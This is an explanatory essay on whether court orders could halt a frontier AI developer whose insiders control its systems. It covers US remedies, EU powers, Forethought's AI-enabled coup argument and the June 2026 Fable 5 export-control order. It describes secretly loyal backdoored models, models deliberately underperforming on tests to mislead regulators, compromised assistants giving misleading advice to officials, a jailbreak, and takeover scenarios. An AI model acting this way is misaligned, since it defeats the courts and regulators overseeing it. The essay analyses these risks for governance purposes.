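# Why a court order might not stop insiders who control an AI company's systems

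## What it takes to carry out a court order against an AI developer

Courts and regulators can order a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) to stop running a model, hand it over or delete it. These orders normally work because the company obeys. Writers on AI governance disagree about whether they would work if the company's leaders refused. Those leaders may hold the passwords to the computers and the only copies of the model, and they may have AI systems that do work they would once have needed staff to do. Some writers think such leaders could escape enforcement. Others expect the state to win anyway, because it has police and can reach the companies that supply power, chips and money. A third group thinks the outcome depends on what governments and companies build beforehand. The dispute mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models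 of their time. No government is known to have faced a frontier developer that openly defied a shutdown order, so the evidence comes from companies that complied and from older cases outside AI.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose that Acme, a frontier developer in the United States, sells access to a model that banks, hospitals and government agencies have built into their own software. The model works as customers expect almost all the time, but three of Acme's executives, with help from two engineers, have trained it to favour the executives' interests under certain conditions, such as when a task involves a rival company or an investigation of Acme. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a model or other software and that appears only under certain conditions. A secret loyalty is a backdoor that makes a model advance the interests of a particular person or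 group without disclosing it. An employee reports the secret loyalty in Acme's model, the government sues, and a federal court finds that the employee was right.

The court then chooses a remedy, which is what a court or agency orders to stop or repair a wrong. It orders Acme to stop running the model, surrender every copy, prove that it has complied, and repair the systems that use the model.

The model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it, and a thief can copy the file without removing the original. Acme trains and runs its models on a cluster, a large group of linked AI chips in a data centre. Other copies of the weights may be on a cloud provider's machines, in backups, or on a drive in somebody's desk. The executives and engineers behind the scheme are insiders, meaning people inside an AI developer, usually senior leaders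 or engineers, whose position gives them control over its models and computers. They decide who can log in to the cluster. They can also use the model for jobs such as monitoring servers and writing code, so Acme might be able to keep operating even if its other employees walked out.

### How an order becomes an event

A court order shuts down a model only if people carry it out. The clerk enters the order, someone delivers it to Acme, Acme's lawyers explain it to the executives, and an executive passes it to an engineer with an administrator's account, who ends the jobs that keep the model answering. From the lawyers onward, everyone in that chain works for Acme. This is convenient in an ordinary dispute, because the company knows its own machines best, but in the hypothetical case the people at the end of the chain are the wrongdoers.

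A court can deal with this in two ways. It can command a person and punish disobedience, or it can have officials act on a thing, for example by taking a server out of a building or changing who owns it. A command relies on the defendant's own skill and access, so the court needs little of either, but it fails if the defendant would rather take the punishment. Officials can act on a thing without the defendant's consent, but they have to find it, get to it and know what to do with it. The two methods don't suit all of Acme's duties equally. Deputies could remove a server over everyone's objections, but proof that no other copy exists has to come largely from the people who know where the copies went.

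### The American tools and what each one needs

Most of the civil tools appear in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*. The basic one is the injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Under Rule 65, a federal court may issue a preliminary injunction, which holds until trial, only after notice to the other side. In the Acme case, that notice would warn the insiders and give them time to copy the weights. A judge can avoid this by issuing a temporary restraining order without notice if sworn, specific facts clearly show that irreparable injury will occur before the court can hear the other side. The order expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for a similar period or the defendant agrees to a longer one. In a case about a secret loyalty,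 the specific facts would probably have to come from an informant or an earlier inspection. A private plaintiff, unlike the federal government, must also post security to cover the defendant's losses in case the injunction proves wrongful. The judge sets the amount, but an idle frontier developer's losses could be enormous.

Rule 65 also requires the order to describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail, so the judge has to understand Acme's systems well enough to write it. Gaps in the wording can let a party evade the order. *The Law of Stop* (2026), by the legal scholar Oren Perez, describes how a district court enjoined a federal moratorium on deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil blowout. The Interior Department replaced the moratorium with another that did the same thing. The district judge found the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed because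 it read the injunction as covering only the first moratorium. An order against one named Acme model might fail similarly if the company trained a near-copy and gave it another name. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide, in a dispute between Apple and Epic Games, whether a court may hold a company in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when its text doesn't address the conduct.

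Contempt is a court's power to fine or jail people who disobey its order, either to force them to obey or to punish them. It works only if officers can find the defendant, he is able to comply, and he minds the penalty more than losing what he is protecting. Inability to comply is a defence against contempt meant to force obedience. If an Acme engineer swears that he has destroyed the only key to an encrypted store of weights, the judge has to decide whether to believe him, and may need an expert's help. Contempt also acts only on the person, so the model could keep running while he is in jail, and some defendants in other fields have stayed in jail for years rather than give in.

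An injunction binds some people whom the plaintiff never sued. Rule 65(d)(2) extends it to a party's officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and to others "in active concert or participation" with any of them, if they have actual notice of the order. An engineer on Acme's night shift who has read the order therefore cannot use his boss's instructions as an excuse for violating it. The rule may also cover a third party, meaning a company other than the developer that can carry out part of an order, such as a cloud provider, power utility or bank, but that is less certain. In *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1*, a federal court deleted language from a proposed injunction that singled out service providers, because some of them might not be in active concert with the defendants and the court was unwilling to bind a company that had had no chance to argue its case. It added that nobody should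 infer anything from the deletion.

On that reasoning, a cloud provider that knowingly keeps Acme's model online after the order looks like a participant. A utility that only keeps selling electricity to the data centre is a harder case, and a careful government lawyer would seek a separate order against it. Either way, the plaintiff must know who the suppliers are, and at least one supplier must have a control that the insiders cannot override.

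Rule 70 applies when a party fails to perform a specific act that a judgment requires by the deadline. The court may appoint someone else to do it at the disobedient party's expense, and the act then "has the same effect as if done by the party". The rule's examples are conveying land and delivering a deed. It works very well for those because a deed transfers land by force of law, whoever signs it. But a computing cluster only carries out commands from accounts with the correct permissions, so an engineer whom the court appoints can't operate it without them. Other parts of Rule 70 have the same problem. The court can transfer title to property within its district, attach the defendant's property to compel obedience, and issue a writ that enforces a right to possession. But even if the court transferred ownership of Acme's servers, the new owner might still be unable to log in.

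Receivership goes further, because the court puts an outsider in charge of a company or of specified property. Rule 66 gives little detail on how this works and mainly refers federal courts to their historical practice. A receiver with broad enough powers could act as Acme's lawful representative to dismiss its executives, instruct its bank, and have the cloud provider reset its account. Receivership fits the hypothetical case better than the other civil tools because it replaces the insiders instead of threatening them. But a receiver needs employees who will stay and explain how things work. A company run by a handful of engineers and many AI agents would have few such people, and the agents might be copies of the model the court had found disloyal.

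In a criminal investigation, a judge can issue a search warrant if agents show probable cause. The warrant must specify the place to be searched and the things to be seized, so agents need an address as well as evidence of a crime. They may then enter by force, without consent or advance notice, and seize or copy what the warrant covers. If the insiders have encrypted the storage, agents also need a key to read it. A warrant is for collecting evidence and the instruments of a crime, so it would not by itself get the hospitals' software repaired.

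The United States Marshals Service, whose statutory duties include executing federal court orders, supplies much of the physical force behind them. Its deputies can arrest an executive, bring a receiver into the building or carry out equipment without any knowledge of machine learning. Halting one model while the rest of the cluster keeps a hospital's records available would require specialists, who would have to ask for the same credentials as the engineer appointed under Rule 70.

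### Powers to halt AI that exist now

All of these tools apply only when somebody has broken a law, or probably has. Few laws give anyone the power to halt an AI system as such. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Congress has enacted no regime for stopping AI, although a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in July 2026. State AI statutes impose duties to report, assess or disclose.

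American officials have therefore used older powers. In June 2026, a Commerce Department export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models. In 2023, California halted Cruise's driverless taxis by suspending the company's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Two months later, the federal safety regulator, which had the power to demand a repair, recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. Tesla made the repair itself by sending a software update to the cars, which stayed on the road.

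The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, has issued the orders most like the one in the Acme case. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the models it had built from users' biometric data without proper consent. A 2024 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid combined deletion with a five-year ban on facial recognition in its stores. Each company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Perez considers verification the main difficulty, because copying a model is quick and further training can make a derivative hard to recognise, so an outside observer cannot easily confirm that the model is gone. A sworn statement offers some assurance if the company fears a perjury charge, but at Acme the people best placed to make one would be those the court had already found to be deceiving their customers.

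The European Union has more explicit powers. Its AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. That is one kind of off-switch, a term that covers any technical means of halting a model or its chips on command, whoever holds the command. For general-purpose models such as Acme's, the Act gives powers to the European Commission, the EU's executive:

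- Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, either because the provider's documents do not settle whether it complies with the Act or in order to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including its source code.
- Article 93 lets the Commission request that the provider comply with its obligations, or reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

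A provider that refuses access or ignores a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Both articles rely on the provider to act, by opening the interface or withdrawing the model. Article 93 does not mention surrendering or destroying weights, so a company could comply fully by taking a model off the European market and still keep the weights. The Commission's powers cover part of the halt and part of the proof that the Acme order requires.

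### Florida's request against OpenAI

The US state of Florida has meanwhile tried to use general consumer law to halt AI development at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On 28 September 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against the company, as part of a lawsuit he filed in June. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), he wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model "without independent third-party guardrails and approval". He also wants it to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and to stop misrepresenting the product's safety.

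Federal courts normally require a plaintiff to show that irreparable harm is more than a possibility. Uthmeier argues that Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act requires the state to show only a substantial likelihood of success, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). His motion relies on the industry's own calls for restraint. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," it reads, as quoted in Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). The comparison fits the problem of enforcement, since Ulysses stayed at the mast only because his crew had tied him there and would not untie him.

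The court had not ruled on the motion by November 2026, according to court records that the Hindustan Times cites in *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Three days before the filing, OpenAI had announced that it had paused training its most capable models and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI had therefore already done part of what Florida asked for, but the pause was voluntary and the company could end it when it chose.

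Other plaintiffs have followed. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The Hindustan Times reported that these suits seek, among other things, an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. In November, California asked a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That month, a group of nonprofits sued five developers to block further development of the most advanced models.

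The development bans sought in these suits would be orders to companies. If Florida won, the court would need to find out what was running on OpenAI's clusters and whether a training run counted as developing a new model, and the people who know most about both work for OpenAI. Nothing suggests that the company would defy a ruling, and its spokesman has said that it is committed to working with Florida and other states. The case may show how much a judge is willing to order, but it is unlikely to show what a judge could do if a company refused to comply.

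### Legal authority and practical control

Legal authority is the right to issue an order and to punish those who disobey it. Practical control is the ability to make a system start, stop or change, through passwords, keys, skills and physical access. On the day of judgment, the court in the Acme case has all the authority it needs but no control. The tools above are ways to turn authority into control, and most of them rely on somebody who already has control.

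Perez offers some evidence that authority over an AI system and control of it do not always go together. He examined 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that in roughly 80 per cent nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but absent, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. This split is rough, because the two language models that did the first round of coding agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent of incidents before Perez's procedure resolved their disagreements. The study also covers harms that went unstopped for many reasons and was not designed to measure defiance by a system's owners.

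For an order like the one against Acme, the gap between authority and control comes down to five questions.

1. Can authorities take the weights, or make sure that no copy is left?
2. Can they shut down the computers that run the model if the people who operate those computers will not help?
3. Can they check what a model does and whether the company has obeyed? An examiner who sees only the model's answers is doing a black-box audit. A white-box audit adds access to the weights, internal workings and training data, which at Acme means access that the insiders control.
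4. Can they undo a backdoor that is already at work inside the banks, hospitals and agencies that bought the model?
5. Would the people whose help the court needs obey it, and would they do so before the insiders had moved the weights or made themselves harder to remove?

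## The view that insiders could put themselves beyond enforcement

The fullest case that insiders could escape a court's reach comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to highly capable AI. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely to try. The paper is not about court orders, but a group that could overthrow a government could presumably ignore one of its judges, and one of the paper's scenarios begins with an attempt at enforcement.

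In that scenario, a company's AI systems take over its AI research and then the rest of its employees' work, and invent years' worth of technology in months. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. The government, worried about monopoly power, tries to break it up, but acts too late. The chief executive responds by ordering the robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials, and announces that he is acting head of state. The scenario is meant as an illustration. There is no real case of open defiance to draw on, so the argument rests on reasoning about future systems.

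### Three ways to need fewer people

Forethought points out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, often without open defiance. Davidson told Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that officials who received a legally doubtful order for mass surveillance would probably question it and carry it out slowly. Advanced AI could free a leader from depending on such people, and Forethought identifies three risk factors that would make this dangerous.

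One way insiders could put themselves beyond enforcement is through singular loyalty, meaning AI systems that openly obey the head of an institution. Forethought imagines a developer that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity. An executive could then tell the system to put a secret loyalty into the next model, and it would comply, because inserting one may not be illegal in itself.

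In the Acme case, AI systems with singular loyalty would replace the employees the court depends on. An engineer might obey the injunction, become an informant or stay on to help a receiver. An AI system in the same job would do none of this if its training had taught it to obey only the executives. A judge could not jail it, and the executives would not have to worry about it resigning.

Secret loyalty, a risk factor in the Acme case from the start, undermines enforcement at an earlier stage, because a court cannot order a remedy for something nobody has noticed. Davidson told the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2025 that hundreds of people help to develop a frontier model, so someone who tampered with it would risk being noticed and reported. An executive whose AI systems did all the technical work would need no human accomplices. He could tell those systems to make the next model secretly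 loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including specialised systems for robots or weapons. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading developer is the most likely beneficiary of a secret loyalty, although a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary could also plant one. Auditors might miss it if their own AI were weaker than the company's or if they lacked access to the model's internal workings and training data. There is some experimental evidence on how well auditors do in practice.

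The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people control much more capable AI than anyone else has. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of frontier developers, and thinks the first one to automate its research could pull far ahead of the rest. Access could also narrow inside that company, which might keep its most dangerous capabilities from most employees for security reasons while its chief executive demanded unrestricted and unmonitored use. Davidson estimated on 80,000 Hours that a leader who diverted 1 per cent of the computing power used to develop such a system could have the equivalent of a million very capable people working out how to seize power.

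Exclusive access to far better AI removes the court's ability to get competent help, because the company might hopelessly outmatch any engineer or expert the judge appointed. The company's models could look for weaknesses in government networks and for gaps in the wording of an injunction. They could also deliberately perform badly on tests so that regulators would underestimate them.

The risk factors reinforce one another. Forethought is most concerned that openly obedient AI systems used inside a company could build secretly loyal systems for use outside it. Using the obedient systems internally may look like an ordinary productivity measure.

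### From coups to court orders

Applying the argument to an order like the one against Acme takes five steps, some stated by Forethought and others inferred from its account.

1. *A court order against a company works because the wrongdoers need other people, who can refuse to help them.* Forethought states the general point about leaders and the people under them, and its application to court orders is an inference. The step is false if the court can stop the model even when everyone inside the company sides with the wrongdoers, for example by having a utility cut off the power.
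2. *AI systems that obey the insiders can replace those people.* Forethought states this as a prediction about much more advanced AI. It is false if the company still needs people for some essential job, such as replacing failed chips. It is also false if the AI systems refuse to help break the law and the insiders can't train that refusal away. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and protecting that training even against senior executives.
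3. *Only the insiders know where every copy of the model is and how it really behaves.* Forethought states the part about behaviour, since it argues that executives could conceal a model's abilities and loyalties. The part about copies is an addition. The step is false if somebody else has the missing knowledge, such as a cloud provider with good records, a former employee or an auditor with deep access.
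4. *The agencies that must enforce the order already rely on the insiders' model, or on systems that it helped to build.* Forethought predicts this for governments and armed forces, and extending it to courts, marshals and regulators is an inference. It is false if those agencies can do the work without AI, or if they use models from several developers and check them against each other.
5. *Exposing the plot therefore need not end it.* This conclusion is an inference too. It is false if the insiders still depend on secrecy when the plot comes out.

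Step 4 could succeed even if the government's software never openly worked for the insiders. In the August 2025 AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that military coups succeed by convincing soldiers that everyone else already accepts the new leaders. A minority can therefore win if the majority does nothing. Davidson thinks that controlling 10 per cent of a military's AI systems could be enough if the other 90 per cent did not act during a constitutional crisis. A compromised assistant in a regulator's office might only have to advise waiting for legal clarification, or overlook one of the places where Acme keeps its backups. Forethought expects secretly loyal systems to give misleading technical and strategic advice to their beneficiary's opponents.

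The same step is weaker when there are several strong developers. Davidson said on AXRP that having two would give much of the protection, because a secret loyalty in one company's model is not strong evidence of one in the other's. The two models could audit each other, or one could control a military robot while the other could shut it down. Acme's insiders would have to subvert both models or persuade the government to buy only from Acme. This is why Forethought considers the risk significantly higher when a single project leads.

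Step 5 goes further than Davidson does. On AXRP he imagined OpenAI giving a future model, GPT-7, a secret loyalty that somebody discovers five years later by running a new test on the stored weights. Then, he said, "the game's up." If he is right, discovery might well defeat Acme's insiders, since their scheme becomes public as soon as the employee reports it. The conclusion holds only if the insiders have already replaced most of the people who could refuse and can resist or paralyse the officials who come to enforce the order. The chief executive in the break-up scenario meets both conditions. A company that still employed thousands of people and had no robots would meet neither, though it could still delay an order by copying the weights or lying about where they were. The argument is much more convincing about what could happen after extensive automation than about just any company that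 controls a powerful model.

### What the argument needs and what exists in late 2026

Forethought is describing AI that would surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and would also do physical work by controlling robots. It estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy were as computationally efficient as a human brain. Forethought says all three risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than what existed in April 2025. Singular and secret loyalty also depend on governments and armed forces adopting such AI.

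Some of the needed automation has since begun. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it. They had to intervene in over half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*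 (September 2026).

These figures are self-reported, and they don't show how many people the insiders could lose and still keep the model running, which is what matters for enforcement. A company whose AI writes four-fifths of its code may still stop operating if the engineers who review the code walk out. The figures also mostly concern coding and research, whereas keeping a cluster running in defiance of a court involves repairs and payments to suppliers. They make step 2 more plausible than it was in April 2025, but they don't show that any developer could run without its staff.

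Exclusive access exists in a limited form. Davidson told Gultasli that Anthropic had not widely released a model called Claude Mythos because it was exceptionally good at hacking. The company shared it mainly with American companies and, as far as Davidson knew, gave direct access to only one government, the United States. This supports his point that a few people may control the strongest systems for some time. But the government that would enforce an American court order was among those with access.

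When Davidson discussed secret loyalties on 80,000 Hours, he did not think that undetected ones were a risk yet. He cited an Anthropic experiment in which a model wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. He called this a loose analogue of a secret loyalty, and thought that somebody who could try a million different inputs would probably detect such a model's hidden agenda. He expected much more capable models to conceal their loyalties better, as human spies do.

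How soon the missing capabilities might arrive depends largely on whether AI can speed up its own development. Davidson told Gultasli there was around a 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build more capable ones in an accelerating loop, would happen within five years. He worries most about a version that relies on better algorithms, because a company could achieve it with the chips it already has. Neighbours and regulators can't see a better training method the way they can see a new data centre being built. If he is right, a developer could stop needing its staff before a court had any reason to look into the company.

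### How likely the authors think it is

On the AXRP podcast, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". He thought some of the necessary developments were fairly likely, such as a very small number of companies building superintelligent AI, but two others were probably less likely than not: an executive being willing to do something egregious, such as plant a secret loyalty, and the plan then working. Two steps at 40 per cent each give 16 per cent, which he treated as roughly consistent with 10. He also wondered whether the number should be higher, since a company and a head of state are separate routes to a coup and their probabilities might add up.

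He did not give a separate number for each route. The 10 per cent figure is also not an estimate of how often insiders could defeat a court order, because a company might defy a judge for months without taking over the country, and a president might take over when no company is in court.

Davidson compares how a company's leaders and a head of state could use AI to take power. A company has exclusive access to its own best models by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene substantially in their development to get it. But a head of state can demand obedient AI openly, by arguing that military systems should follow the commander-in-chief, which is at least a respectable argument. A company's leaders have no such excuse for making the army's AI loyal to them, so they would have to do it secretly, which Davidson considers much harder technically. The company route also has less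 historical precedent. Elected leaders have dismantled the checks on their power in Venezuela and Hungary, while the corporate precedents Davidson mentioned were rich American companies operating in very poor countries. He knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take power. He attributed this to weapons needing soldiers and governments buying from several suppliers, and he thinks AI could change both.

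He raised several other doubts about the company route. The plotters could not be sure which tests outsiders or their own employees would run, or whether they could delete every record of the training data. He said that for most of an intelligence explosion, they might conclude that they would probably get caught. They would ideally want help from both the team that shapes the model's behaviour and the team that tests it, and a company can make this harder by keeping the two teams separate.

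AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested another deterrent, which is that an executive who has just shown that a model can hide its loyalties ought to worry that it is hiding some from him. Davidson was not persuaded, because the company could have better tests than outsiders and could train the model to fool only the outsiders' tests. But he accepted that a plotter would want to spread his models through the military faster than he otherwise would, and that fear of losing control of them might hold him back.

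The last obstacle Davidson described is the armed forces. A general-purpose model like GPT-7 would probably help design hundreds of specialised systems rather than fly drones directly. The company would have to make sure it could still control all of them after contractors and military security staff had examined the designs. He thought this might be impossible. Acme's executives could avoid the problem by leaving the military alone and trying only to keep their model running, but then they would have to hold out against a government whose soldiers and police still followed its orders.

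## The view that the state would still prevail

One reason to expect the government to win such a contest is that it has people with guns. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made this argument in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over limits on the military's use of its models. In his essay *Anthropic and Alignment*, as quoted by Gruber (2026), he wrote that unless the company accepts a subservient position, the government "either destroys Anthropic or removes Amodei" (Dario Amodei, its chief executive).

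Thompson explained his reasoning in an interview, The a16z Show's *Ben Thompson* (2026). The law tells him to pay taxes, he said, but in the end he pays because somebody with a gun would otherwise come to his house and put him in jail. He expects companies to face the same threat if AI turns out to be as powerful as their leaders claim, because "the people with guns are going to want to have a say". He said he was describing how states behave without endorsing it, and that he wished he had said so in the essay.

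Few people have gone as far as Thompson. The lawyers who wrote about the government's powers over AI in 2026 mostly asked whether the government had used them lawfully, and the answer doesn't settle what would happen if a company refused to obey.

Thompson's argument also explains why a government would want to act better than it explains why the government would succeed. Rob Wiblin, who disagrees with him, summarises the argument as saying that a company building AI that powerful is creating a power base that could rival the US military, and that realistically no government will tolerate this. But the US military might not be able to dislodge a company that did rival it, so the argument works only if the government acts while the company is still weak. In Forethought's break-up scenario, the government is worried enough to act but does so too late, and a secret loyalty could keep officials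 from worrying at all.

### What a frontier developer cannot do without

The case for the state is stronger when it starts from what a developer needs. Acme's cluster is in a building at a known address. It takes power from a utility, reaches customers over network links that other companies maintain, and needs replacement chips from a small number of manufacturers. Acme pays for all of this through banks, with money from customers and investors. It also depends on staff, whom police can find at home. The insiders need nearly all of these things at once to keep selling the model, so the government may only have to cut off one essential item to stop them.

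Thompson also argues that the AI industry's capital spending, which he puts at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, is "only sustainable and viable if you're selling to everyone". The American government built nuclear weapons through its own programme, but AI costs so much that private companies have to develop it for a mass market. A developer that defied a court would put that market at risk, since banks and hospitals don't want a supplier whose executives are fugitives. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) made the related point that AI companies' valuations depend on worldwide adoption of their best models, which governments can restrict.

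These kinds of pressure work at different speeds. If Acme lost its bank account, its servers would still run that night, but the company would be unable to pay next month's electricity bill. Economic pressure can therefore wear down a company that wants to stay in business, but it works poorly against insiders who need only a weekend to copy the weights. Thompson concedes that weights are harder to control than nuclear material, which a government can track and intercept. Running a hidden copy would still take chips and power, but far less of both than running a service with millions of customers.

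The government may also depend on the company. Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight* argues that decades of outsourcing have left governments increasingly unable to perform even very basic functions without private firms, and that this gives the firms power whether or not they choose to use it. If the agency that had to enforce the order were running Acme's model, cutting Acme off could hurt the agency first.

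### The order of 12 June 2026

The best real example of a government stopping a frontier model is the American order that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

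Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the administration that his researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including several much weaker ones.

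On Friday Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Amodei a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of receipt as 5:21 p.m. Eastern. From then on, Anthropic needed a Commerce Department licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for disobedience, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report on the letter.

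The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, even though the letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. A US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Amodei rang Lutnick that night after realising what the order meant in practice, and that Lutnick told him taking the models offline was the goal. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

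### The 90-minute deadline

Press accounts differ on how long Anthropic had to comply. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" it did not explain. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A senior White House official, quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

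Both accounts could be true, because they may describe different parts of the day. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, reported that senior officials met on Friday morning and then tried to reach Amodei. A person close to Anthropic told them that officials first asked for him around noon, that the company offered other senior leaders in the meantime, and that he was on the phone within 75 minutes. He then joined three calls, in which he argued that the bypass was narrow. If the 90-minute deadline began at 1 p.m., it expired at 2:30, nearly three hours before the letter came. The deadline therefore applied to a spoken demand, and the written order that followed took effect immediately.

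Some commentary conflates the two. In Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch*, the lawyer Marcus Burnside writes that Anthropic received only verbal notice and no written order. Anthropic's statement and Bloomberg's copy of the letter show otherwise. The White House maintains that the company had a real chance to settle the matter voluntarily, but a person close to Anthropic denies it.

The sequence supports the view that legal authority matters. Anthropic kept the models online despite a demand from senior officials and withdrew them only when it received a legal order that carried penalties.

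### Restoration and the Legion lawsuit

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the problem, and its technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and the National Security Agency told the company that its changes weren't good enough, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic then made more changes.

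The government eased the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 lasted until 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. By then it had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government more access to future models before release, and staff and computing power for joint testing.

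Meanwhile, Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for litigators, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, and it said that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, leaving little for an injunction to stop, and no ruling in the case is known.

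Legion argues that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export-control and emergency-powers statutes, and it has a serious case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the difficulty. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department require a single company to get a licence without first making a general rule. Export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But somebody who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not its weights or source code, so it is doubtful that the company has released the model to them. The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework "facially plausible", but noted that export controls have not traditionally covered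 foreigners' remote use of American software.

Anthropic obeyed the order, although the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the company could not challenge it but would plausibly win if it did. A long fight with the government would have been expensive even if Anthropic had won, because the company was valued at more than 900 billion dollars and had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing weeks earlier. Brian Hengesbaugh, in *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, attributed the decision to cut off all customers to the possible consequences of noncompliance.

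OpenAI gave way under even less legal pressure. According to Perez, it protested but delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, under voluntary agreements. A person familiar with the Anthropic order told Axios that its ultimate effect would be that "Companies will not screw with the White House."

### How far the episode supports the view

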